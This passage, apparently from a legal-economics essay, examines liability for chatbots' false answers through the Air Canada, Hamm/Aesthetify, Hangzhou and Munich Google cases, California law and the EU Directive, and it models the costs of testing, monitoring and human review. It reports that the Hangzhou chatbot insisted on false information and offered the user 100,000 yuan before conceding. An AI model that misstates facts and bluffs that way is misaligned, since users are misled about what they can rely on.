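Because the answers were the company's own conduct, the judges did not need to ask how careful it had been. They added that the company would also have lost under a duty of care. The care required depends on how likely the violation is, how serious it is, how much effort prevention takes, and what the defendant stands to gain. The first three factors are the terms of the Hand formula.

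The judges thought the error was easy to foresee. People considering cosmetic treatment want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked for it. It should have expected patients to ask the chatbot about this and realised that the chatbot might make up an answer. The later repair showed that the error was easy to prevent, so the company should have prevented it before launch. The judges left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question.

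This part of the judgment suggests that, before launch, deployers should ask the chatbot the questions that matter most to their customers and block any false answers they find. For the refund shop, questions about returning clearance items would be among the most important.

The judges used the repair as evidence, which could make other companies slower to fix their chatbots. To avoid discouraging repairs, American federal courts generally exclude such evidence when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence. But leaving a false answer online after a complaint would usually be riskier for the company than fixing it.

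### What an injunction does to incentives

The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims and to pay the €260 and the costs of the case. Each culpable breach of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Aesthetify could not avoid the order by showing that it had been careful, but it might avoid a fine if the chatbot repeated a claim despite sound safeguards, because the breach might not be culpable.

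Such orders give companies a strong reason to fix known errors but only a weak reason to look for them in advance. A company that signs and pays promptly pays €260 for a first false answer, plus the cost of the fix. Repeating the same answer could cost it almost a thousand times as much. The order also covers only the three claims about specialist titles, so if the chatbot misstated the risks of a treatment, somebody would have to complain again.

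The association's role partly makes up for this. A patient who chose a clinic because of a false title might never learn the truth, but a consumer body can look for false answers itself and doesn't need a patient to bring a case. A company that expects someone to test its chatbot this way has more reason to test it first.

The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, but it is unclear whether Aesthetify appealed. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the case as not final in June 2026. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects the Federal Court to take up the question. In late November the German article *KI-Chatbots* (2026) still presented the ruling as a warning to insurance brokers who use chatbots.

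### A general-purpose chatbot in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case that it publicised on 29 December 2025. In June 2025, a user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus, stood by it when he objected, and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He then sued the company that had developed and ran the chatbot for 9,999 yuan.

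The judges held that the chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan was not binding. They reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make promises, that the company had not used the chatbot to announce a promise, and that the user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated one.

For the false information, they applied negligence, which Chinese lawyers call fault liability. The Chinese-language report 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) gives their four reasons for rejecting the strict liability that applies to defective products:

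- A general-purpose chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable standard for inspecting its quality.
- Its answers are not usually highly dangerous.
- Its provider cannot foresee or control them well enough.
- Strict liability might hold back the AI industry.

The judges then said that a careful provider must screen strictly for content the law forbids and use the technical safeguards common in its industry. It must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a timely alert when a user has a lot at stake. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in the same report that a provider is automatically at fault if its chatbot produces forbidden content, but only has to make reasonable efforts to keep answers accurate. For forbidden content, this version of negligence works much like strict liability.

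The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The judges considered these measures enough. In CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons add that the company had also completed the security filings that Chinese rules require. The court would expect more of chatbots for healthcare, psychological counselling or companionship. The full judgment was not public when the lawyers wrote in February 2026.

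The claim also failed because the user had not proved a loss. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information and pursuing his claim, but he offered no evidence. The judges also found that the false information had not materially affected his decision. Neither side appealed.

This ruling rewards providers for matching their competitors' practices and being able to prove it. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises them to keep incident logs and old versions of their warnings. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers describe the required reliability as the average market level. That standard may be too low if the whole industry lags, a problem Learned Hand addressed in *The T.J. Hooper*. But a judge of the Hangzhou court said in a comment published with the newspaper report that the standard of care will keep developing as courts decide new cases.

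### How much the rule explains

The three courts applied different rules, but their results differed mostly because the facts differed. The table gives the probable result of each case under either of two other rules.

| | Actual result | Under the Hangzhou court's version of negligence | Under strict liability for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Air Canada** | Pays $812.02 | Probably pays, because it showed no precautions | Pays |
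| **Aesthetify** | Must stop making the claims | Probably at fault, because it had no safeguard against an obvious error about medical qualifications | Pays any patient who proves a loss |
| **Hangzhou provider** | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing, because the user proved no loss |

The Hangzhou judges' reasons for rejecting strict liability do not fit Air Canada's chatbot well. It had a specific purpose, anyone at the airline could have checked its answers against the published policy, and questions about bereavement fares were easy to predict. The Hangzhou provider had to handle questions on any subject, including every university in the country. Air Canada and Aesthetify also used their chatbots to sell their own services, while the Hangzhou provider did not use its chatbot to sell university places.

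The choice of liability rule would decide the case if a company had taken good care with a narrow sales chatbot and the chatbot still misled a customer who lost money. The refund shop is in this position once it tests and monitors its agent. Under the Hangzhou approach, it would probably owe nothing for the agent's 3,000 wrong promises a year, but under Rivers's reasoning, it might owe damages to every customer who sued.

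The two rulings on technical safeguards also suggest that the liability rule matters. Aesthetify said its chatbot had learned only from the company's own website texts and FAQs, which were stored in a searchable database and contained no false claims about its directors. This sounds like the retrieval technique that counted in the Hangzhou provider's favour, but it made no difference in Hamm, because the judges there looked at whether the company had prevented this particular error.

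### Disclaimers and the duty to check

Air Canada and Aesthetify both argued that customers could have found the truth elsewhere on their websites. Aesthetify added that people know AI makes mistakes and so will check what a chatbot tells them. The Hamm judges saw no evidence for this. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes than people. They also doubted that Aesthetify would have put a chatbot on its website if it had expected patients to distrust it.

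Google lost a similar argument in Munich, in a case about reputation rather than customer service. When someone searched for a publisher together with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results, described the publisher as a scam that lured customers into subscription traps. The overview had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies. On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), held that the overview was Google's own statement and that Google had to stop making it, whether or not Google was at fault.

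Google argued that users know they must check AI summaries and can do so through the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where the newspaper is responsible for a complete statement even if the article inside would correct it. They added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to read every linked page. Google's argument is also weaker when the victim is a third party. The publisher whose reputation was at stake couldn't protect itself by checking, and the users who could check had much less reason to.

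The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to the news report *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Other German courts have ruled similarly. Vetrugno mentions rulings in Frankfurt and Hamburg in September 2025, and Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports an injunction from Aachen over false claims in Google's AI Mode about a senior doctor.

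The Hangzhou court, by contrast, treated warnings as part of due care. Whether this is sensible depends on the kind of warning. A general notice costs almost nothing, so a company that could avoid liability by posting one would have no reason to pay for testing or monitoring.

Suppose the refund shop drops testing and monitoring and puts a notice under the chat window. The agent is then wrong in 1% of conversations, so each customer's expected loss is $1. If a million customers each spent two minutes reading the returns policy and always understood it, nobody would rely on a wrong promise, but at $20 an hour their time would be worth about $667,000. Testing and monitoring cost less, at $550,000 a year including the harm that remains. Most customers would probably ignore the notice, though, and most of the original $1,000,000 of harm would return.

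A specific warning can be much more useful. The shop could have its agent send customers to the written policy only when they ask about clearance items or have more than $1,000 at stake. Few customers would have to check the policy, and for those who did, it would usually be worth the time. The Hangzhou court's timely alerts are specific warnings, unlike the notice on a welcome page. Air Canada's link might have worked as one if the chatbot had told passengers to read the page before booking.

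The decisions against companies do not rule out this defence. The Munich judges noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so they did not have to decide how a clear warning would have affected the case. Rivers did not consider whether Air Canada's contract terms protected the airline, because he never saw them.

### California's AB 316

A California statute known as AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

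The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, uses *Moffatt* as its example of a company trying this defence, but acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with it. The statute therefore changes few results for now. Aesthetify's version of the argument failed in Germany without any such law.

AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that their AI system did not cause it, or that someone else was at fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still use such evidence to support their other defences.

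A shop that took due care would therefore still win a negligence case in California. The shop and the developer could also blame each other, since the ban covers only blaming the AI system itself. Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" and said it will hold up as the technology develops (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

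AB 316 may become more useful as agents act more independently. If autonomy were a defence, a company could improve its legal position by supervising its agent less, a danger Kolt sees in a naive use of agency law. Under the approach in the Senate briefing, ordinary negligence gives companies a reason to test and monitor their systems, and AB 316 prevents them from escaping that incentive by giving up control.

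### Strict liability under the name of negligence

DLA Piper sees *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. One could even argue that courts already apply strict liability to company chatbots and that findings such as Rivers's are a formality.

The comparison with a static page supports this reading. A company can remove nearly all the errors from a page by proofreading it once, so an error that remains is good evidence of carelessness. No affordable amount of testing and monitoring can make a language model that accurate. If courts expect a chatbot to be as accurate as a page, every wrong answer breaches the standard. The refund shop would then be liable for all 3,000 of its wrong promises, even though it took the precautions that were worth their cost.

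*Moffatt* is weak evidence for this. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had been careful, and Rivers also ruled against it on the tariff, the price of the reduced fare and the coupon because it had failed to produce evidence. He may have decided the question of care for the same reason. If so, the decision is closer to Ramakrishnan's proposal to presume carelessness unless the company disproves it, and an airline that brought its test results might have won. A later court could go either way, because a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

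Moffatt also had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. A travel agent who booked bereavement fares every week might have lost the same case. Strict liability would not require reasonable reliance unless the victim's carelessness were a defence.

The German rulings explicitly apply strict liability, but only to orders to stop. German courts generally require fault before awarding damages for unfair competition or injury to reputation. The difference is reasonable, since compensating for every past error could be far more expensive for a careful company than obeying an order not to repeat a false statement. The rulings therefore leave open whether a careful German deployer would have to compensate a customer who lost money. In assessing the duty of care, the Hamm judges considered foreseeability and the effort of prevention, as a court applying negligence should.

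The claim of hidden strict liability is most plausible for predictable questions about a company's own terms. Courts will rarely excuse an error there, because the company can look up the right answer and test for it. Errors on unusual questions are harder to foresee, so they may be easier to excuse. The Hamm judges did not decide what happens when a user asks a loaded question. None of these courts had to decide a case in which the deployer proved it had properly tested and monitored a sales chatbot that still misled a customer and caused her a loss.

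A court's decision in that case could make a difference of $300,000 a year to the refund shop, so the shop has good reason to keep its test reports and monitoring logs in the meantime.

### What the companies changed

Aesthetify's chatbot and Google's overview had both changed before a court ruled against either company. Air Canada had noted that its chatbot's error needed correcting a year before Rivers's decision, but Rivers did not mention whether the airline made the correction or what it cost.

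Aesthetify's changes are better documented. The company instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt*, German for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's answers. The filter is crude because it presumably also keeps the chatbot from telling patients about the specialist titles that some of the company's doctors did hold.

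Google changed its overview more slowly. According to the publisher, which complained on 2 February 2026, the overview was still much the same eight days later. By the time of the judgment, a search brought up new text with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning. The judges still granted the injunction and noted that Google had not checked the overview against its sources even after the complaint.

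Each change, made or planned, concerned a particular answer. Neither Rivers nor the Hamm judges mentioned what the company spent on the repair, or whether it began testing and monitoring its chatbot more broadly, so their decisions cannot show whether liability led to more spending on reliability.

Cost does not seem to have kept Aesthetify from preventing its chatbot's error. The company fixed the chatbot as soon as it received a letter asking for €260, though it refused to pay. It could have found the error before launch by asking the chatbot whether the company's two best-known doctors were specialists.

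## How each rule divides spending among testing, monitoring and human oversight

Unlike Aesthetify's error, most shortcomings in a deployer's precautions are hard to judge afterwards. A customer who sues over a wrong refund promise may obtain the shop's test report, but neither she nor the court can easily tell whether the person who reviewed the answer was paying attention.

Under negligence, a deployer has a legal reason to spend money on a precaution only if a court will take it into account. Shavell gives the example of a driver checking his rear-view mirror. A court can't observe how often he checks, so it can't make this part of due care, and a driver who is liable only for negligence has no legal reason to check. A strictly liable driver pays for the accidents that checking would have prevented, so he has the right incentive to check regardless of what a court can observe.

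The three precautions for the refund agent differ in how visible they are:

| | Testing | Monitoring | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost a year** | $150,000, much of it fixed | $100,000, partly rising with the number of conversations | $250,000, nearly all wages |
| **How long it lasts** | Until the model, the policy or the agent's instructions change | As long as the software runs, though somebody must act on its alerts | One answer |
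| **Record it leaves** | Questions, answers, scores and dates | Conversations, alerts and what the staff did about them | Reviewers' names, times and approvals |
| **What an outsider can judge** | Whether the shop tested the obvious questions | Whether the system flags the disputed answer when an expert replays it | Staffing and training, but hardly anyone's attention |

A shop can make human review easier for a court to judge by planting errors in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers catch 100 of 200 planted wrong promises, the court can look at a 50% catch rate instead of a staffing plan. Airports similarly test screeners by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of harmless bags.

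### Two mistakes a court could make

Suppose a court knows to ask about testing but not about monitoring. A shop that tests its agent then meets the standard and pays only $150,000 a year. Monitoring would cost another $100,000 and save the shop nothing in damages, so the shop drops it. Its customers lose $500,000 instead of $300,000, and the total cost rises from $550,000 to $650,000.

Now suppose the court demands too much and treats any shop without human review as careless. A shop that adds review to testing and monitoring pays $500,000 for precautions and owes no damages. Without review, it would pay $250,000 for precautions and $300,000 in damages, or $550,000. The shop therefore adds review, and the total cost is again $650,000.

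| | Shop's choice under negligence | Shop pays | Customers bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court sets the right standard | Testing and monitoring | $250,000 | $300,000 | **$550,000** |
| Court considers only testing | Testing | $150,000 | $500,000 | $650,000 |
| Court also demands human review | All three | $500,000 | $150,000 | $650,000 |

Under strict liability, the shop chooses testing plus monitoring in all three cases because it pays for the harm even if the court finds its precautions adequate.

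The two mistakes cost society the same here, but customers would much prefer the second, in which the court demands too much. That mistake is also easier to correct. The shop adds review only because leaving it out would make the shop liable for every wrong promise. If the shop had to pay only for the errors that review would have caught, it would owe $150,000 in damages, spend $400,000 in all, and sensibly leave review out. Adjusting damages can't correct the first mistake, because a court that finds the shop careful awards nothing.

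A shop can overspend heavily on human review. Once it tests and monitors, review prevents $150,000 of harm a year, but a shop facing full liability would pay up to $300,000 for it. The overspending can also spread, because if many shops buy review to be safe, judges may come to regard it as industry custom and consider shops without it careless.

A court may also notice that a precaution exists without being able to tell whether it works. Suppose a $20,000 program stores the agent's conversations but almost never flags anything, and judges can't tell it from the $100,000 system. The shop will buy the cheaper one, which brings its spending on precautions to $170,000. Its customers then lose $500,000, and the total of $670,000 is higher than if the court had ignored monitoring.

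### Precautions that people must repeat

*The American Negligence Rule* (2019), by the legal scholar Mark Grady, divides precautions into durable and nondurable ones, which helps to predict which precautions courts will judge badly. A durable precaution is like capital because a company buys it once, as with a fence or a fire escape, and it protects people for years. A nondurable precaution is like labour because somebody has to do it repeatedly, such as checking a blind spot or counting the sponges after an operation. Often a company needs both kinds, since somebody has to check the fence for holes. Sometimes one replaces the other, as when a car has a device that monitors the blind spot.

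He also separates a plan from a lapse in carrying it out. A surgeon who never counts sponges has a bad plan, and a court can compare the cost of counting with the harm it prevents. The case is harder when a surgeon always counts but miscounts once, because even a hospital that spends the right amount on care will sometimes leave a sponge in a patient, and it is hard to tell from one sponge whether the hospital's overall error rate was too high.

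According to Grady, American courts use cost-benefit analysis to stop juries from demanding durable precautions that aren't worth their cost, but hardly ever do this for lapses in routine, repeated precautions. Juries may therefore either forgive a lapse or hold the defendant liable for it, even when it was part of an efficient rate of mistakes. Courts have let juries forgive pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug and drivers who hit the car in front and offered no excuse.

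A set of test questions is fairly durable, although the shop must rerun it after every change. Monitoring software resembles the blind-spot device because it checks the millionth conversation as thoroughly as the first, and only the response to its alerts depends on somebody's attention. Human review is almost entirely labour. A court can judge the shop's plan for it, such as how many answers each person must read in an hour, but the lawsuit will usually be about one answer that a reviewer let through.

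If courts treated every such miss as careless, human review would lose its legal advantage. Where a court required all three precautions, a shop that complied would still owe $150,000 for the 1,500 wrong promises its reviewers missed, bringing its total cost to $650,000. Testing and monitoring without review would cost $550,000, including all damages. The shop would therefore skip review, which is the best choice because review isn't worth its cost for this agent. The court's mistake in treating every miss as careless would cancel out its mistake in requiring review. In a pharmacy where review was worth its cost, treating every miss as careless would weaken the reason to have a pharmacist check the answers.

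Cooter and Porat argue in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* that reasonable people lapse from time to time, and that making them pay for reasonable lapses distorts how careful they are. It also affects which activities they choose, because some are more prone to lapses than others. Shavell reaches a related result for people who can control their general attentiveness but not their attention at each moment. If a court judges them on their attention at a particular moment, they will tend to take too much care. A shop facing such a court might give its reviewers more time per answer than the errors justify, or stop using reviewers.

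Courts may be more forgiving than these arguments imply. *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* (1993) finds that courts do allow for the effort of remembering, and that juries may decide a reasonable person could forget. But De Mot and Depoorter (2010), in *Technology & Torts*, argue that the fear of liability itself makes repeated precautions harder to remember. Their concern seems to apply to a reviewer who has to check the same answer for wrong promises, stray addresses and forbidden topics. Adding another check, even a reasonable one, can make her worse at the others.

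### How well tests predict errors in use

It takes many tests to establish a low error rate, so a test report can be weaker evidence in court than it looks. If an agent answers 500 different refund questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.3%, the shop would need about 1,000 correct answers and no wrong ones.

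Repeating each question matters too, because many errors appear only on some runs. An agent that misstates the clearance rule on one run in five will pass a single test of it 80% of the time, four in a row 41% of the time, and ten in a row 11% of the time. A judge who knew this would ask the shop how many times it ran each question, as well as how many questions it had.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues measured the reliability of 14 models in twelve ways, including whether an agent gave the same result on repeated runs and whether it coped with small changes to its task. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Stronger models have appeared since, but the finding suggests that a higher benchmark score doesn't prove a deployer can test less.

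Repeating a test many times helps only if the test resembles the agent's real work. Shops often have another AI model play the customer because hiring people is slow and expensive. Preethi Seshadri and colleagues checked this practice in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) by having people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in retail tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers also underestimated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

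Nine points is much larger than the 0.2-point gap a shop must detect to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 0.3%. But neither study followed an agent from its tests into a company's own conversations, so a court can't use them to estimate how many errors to expect from an agent that passed.

A shop can find that out only from its own conversations. It also learns from its logs what customers ask, which lets it write better tests. The refund figures therefore understate the harm done by the court that considers only testing, because a shop that stops monitoring will gradually test its agent on the wrong questions.

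### How often human reviewers catch errors

Human review costs the refund shop 25 cents a conversation, which pays for 45 seconds of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour. She can read 640 conversations in an eight-hour day. If the shop also tests and monitors the agent, about two of those conversations contain a wrong promise, and she is assumed to catch one.

That may be optimistic. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Reading refund conversations is a different task, but the reviewer's targets are even rarer, and they become rarer with every improvement in the agent.

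Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is good reason to doubt it, adds to the difficulty. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for those given sound advice.

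The trial was small, and it measured the doctors' scores rather than the share of errors they caught. But the doctors were experts with recent training and had far more than 45 seconds for each case, so a reviewer in a call centre would probably be at least as easy to mislead.

These findings make a court's demand for human review of the refund agent look even less sensible. Once the shop tests and monitors, reviewers would have to catch 83% of the remaining errors to be worth $250,000. If they caught 30%, they would prevent only $90,000 of harm. Reviewers would be more useful if the shop sent them only conversations about clearance items or unusually large purchases, where errors are more likely or cost more.

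An outsider can learn little from approval rates about how carefully reviewers check. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. They might be clicking without reading, or nearly all of the requests might be harmless. A reviewer who approves 99.8% of an agent's refund answers could be checking carefully or not at all, because 99.7% of the answers are correct anyway.

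### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When an automated system fails, she argued, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

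A fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how this can work. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its drivers and guard against inattention. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

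Civil liability offers companies less of this protection because an employer pays for its employees' careless mistakes, so a shop can't avoid damages by blaming its own reviewer. A company may be able to avoid them if the overseer isn't an employee, such as an independent doctor who signs off on the agent's advice or a customer who is instructed to check every answer. Negligence then gives the company a reason to appoint an overseer, even one who can't catch the agent's mistakes. De Chiara and colleagues' model contains a similar effect, in which an expert keeps checking an AI system mainly to pass on the liability.

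Under strict liability, a deployer pays for the errors its human overseer misses, so it gains nothing from oversight in name only. It will hire an overseer only if the errors caught would have cost more than the wages. A contributory negligence defence would partly undo this by giving the deployer a reason to make customers responsible for checking.

### When records count against the shop

Monitoring creates evidence that can be used against the deployer. Suppose that on 3 March the refund shop's software flags an answer that misstates the clearance rule, and nobody corrects the agent until June. A customer misled in April can use the monitoring log to prove that the shop knew about the fault and didn't fix it. Without the log, she would have to rely on the single wrong answer she received.

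This can leave a shop worse off if it monitors. Suppose courts are unpredictable, and customers win 60% of their claims against a shop that only tests. The shop expects to pay $150,000 for testing and $300,000 in damages, a total of $450,000. If monitoring didn't change the customers' chances, the shop's expected total would fall to $430,000, and it would adopt monitoring. But if the logs raised their chances to 80%, the total would rise to $490,000, and the shop would choose not to monitor.

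The logs help a shop that acts on them. If it corrects flagged answers within a day and can prove it, customers might win only 30% of their claims, and its bill would be $340,000. The danger is greatest for a company that buys monitoring software without the staff to respond to what it flags.

Lawyers usually advise companies to keep records anyway. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Jorge Monroy, a consultant at Verdict Insight Partners, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. He therefore recommends that companies document their risk controls even for systems that exceed their intended limits. If jurors will assume the worst about a company with no records, it has less to lose by keeping them.

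Under strict liability, what the shop knew doesn't affect whether it must pay, so logs showing that it knew about a problem give it no reason to stop monitoring. Logs could still have a smaller effect, because a customer has to prove that the agent made the promise, and the shop may hold the only copy of the conversation.

### Paying to learn about a risk

Monitoring is partly a way of finding out how dangerous the agent is. Strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of this information and then to take the right care. Kaplow and Shavell (1992) argued that negligence can make companies gather too much, while Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that the result depends on the details of the negligence rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise these two articles, the main works on the subject, in *Liability, Insurance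 and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*.

To see why, suppose the refund shop doesn't know how much harm a wrong promise does. Instead of the $100 assumed so far, the harm is equally likely to be $20 or $180, and the shop could find out which by surveying customers.

- If the shop doesn't know, the average is still $100, so testing plus monitoring is best and the total cost is $550,000.
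- If it learns that the figure is $20, no precaution is worth its cost, and the total is $200,000.
- If it learns that the figure is $180, all three precautions are worthwhile, and the total is $770,000.

With the survey, the expected total is halfway between $200,000 and $770,000, or $485,000. The survey is therefore worth $65,000 to society. A strictly liable shop bears the whole total, so it would pay up to that amount for the survey.

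Under negligence, the answer depends on how the court treats a shop that didn't know the true figure. Suppose first that the court judges every shop by that figure anyway. An informed shop takes the care required and never pays damages, so it spends either nothing or $500,000, an average of $250,000. An uninformed shop would do best to buy all three precautions for $500,000, because being caught without human review when the figure is $180 would be so expensive. It would therefore pay up to $250,000 for the survey, which is too much, even counting the unnecessary precautions the survey would save.

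A court might instead judge the shop by what it knew. An uninformed shop then needs to take only the care suited to the average harm, which costs $250,000. An informed shop also pays $250,000 on average. Because the survey no longer saves the shop any money, the shop wouldn't spend even $1,000 to learn that its errors do nearly twice the harm it assumed.

The same reasoning applies to a shop deciding whether to monitor. A court could treat failing to investigate as careless in itself, but it would then have to estimate what investigating would have cost and what the shop could have expected to learn. Under strict liability, the shop makes that estimate instead of the court.

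Insurance also complicates the result for strict liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that companies that dislike risk and can insure fully at a fair price may prefer not to know whether their activity is dangerous, even if the information is free. This holds under either rule. A company that doesn't know can buy cover at an average premium. If it finds out, it may have to pay the premium for a dangerous activity, and it's then too late to insure against the bad news. Knowing more still leads to better precautions, so whether the company prefers ignorance depends on which effect is larger.

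### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), reduces what a company can gain from withholding its records. Under Article 9, someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Defendants can also seek evidence from the claimant that they need for their defence. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that claimants in many member states previously had no equivalent of the disclosure that is routine in American and English courts. Article 10 covers the burden of proof.

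The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and the link between them. But Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists four situations in which the court may presume part of this in the claimant's favour, unless the company proves otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove.
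- The product breaks mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent that kind of damage.

A pharmacy that presents a drug-advice agent as its own is a manufacturer under the Directive. If the agent recommends a dangerous dose, an injured patient can ask for the pharmacy's test results and the record of the conversation. If the pharmacy refuses, the court can presume that the agent was defective. Good test results are among the few things that could rebut that presumption. Because liability doesn't depend on fault, logs that prove what the pharmacy knew add less to its legal risk than they would in a negligence case.

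If a similar presumption applied to the refund shop, customers might win 90% of their claims instead of 60% when the shop had no monitoring records to produce. Testing alone would then cost the shop $600,000, while testing plus monitoring would cost $490,000 even if its logs were embarrassing, so the shop would choose to monitor.

However, a court can order a company to disclose only evidence that exists, so a judge may be reluctant to say that a company failed to disclose a log it never made. The patient would then have to rely on one of the other presumptions. The third may help her most, since few patients can explain how an AI agent arrived at a dose.

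The presumptions also favour precautions that leave good records. A pharmacy can produce its test scores and logs, but it can't easily document how carefully its pharmacist read each answer. For drug doses, this could shift spending from expert review to testing and logging, even though an error may do enough harm to make the review worth its cost. The pharmacy could get evidence of careful review by planting errors in the pharmacist's queue and recording how many the pharmacist catches.

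None of this applies to the refund agent, because the Directive excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

Whether Europe will fill that gap is uncertain. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the holes left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive with Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups supporting the Commission's president disagree about bringing liability rules back.

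### California's duty to hand customers to a person

A legislature can require a precaution in advance instead of relying on judges' opinions of it. California has done this for one kind of human involvement with AB 1609, which its governor signed on 28 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text.

The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. After that, it must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the combined wait under an hour. It may not present its chatbot as human. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but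 customers can't sue under the law.

The bill's author, Rick Chavez Zbur, argued that automated systems struggle with problems that need judgment, flexibility or empathy. According to the Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), failures can delay access to medicines, health care and other essential services. An outsider can use a clock to check compliance, so this precaution is much easier to enforce than careful review.

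It is a poor safeguard against wrong promises, though, because a customer who believes the agent has no reason to ask for a person. Suppose the refund shop were large enough for the law to apply, and 3% of its customers asked for a clerk. At five minutes each and $20 an hour, those 30,000 conversations would cost $50,000. If customers with wrong promises were no more likely than others to ask, only 90 of the 3,000 would reach a clerk, which would prevent at most $9,000 of harm. The $50,000 would be worth spending only if the clerks also helped customers whom the agent can't help at all.

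It could even reward the wrong kind of improvement. Each handoff takes up a clerk's time, so the business gains if its agent settles more conversations alone. The agent can do that by answering better, but also by answering more confidently, because a customer who is told she can return the lamp will leave satisfied even if the answer is wrong. Vendors' prices can have the same effect. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Zendesk therefore loses money when its agent hands a customer to a human, but not when the agent settles the conversation with a wrong answer.

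Fixed rules are also hard to set at the right level. An earlier version of the bill gave businesses five minutes, and the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called its time limits too rigid. Legislators raised the limit to 15 minutes and added the option of an appointment. The final text also lets a business satisfy the good-faith standard with "commercially reasonable and practicable standards", so a prosecutor may still have to argue about reasonable care.

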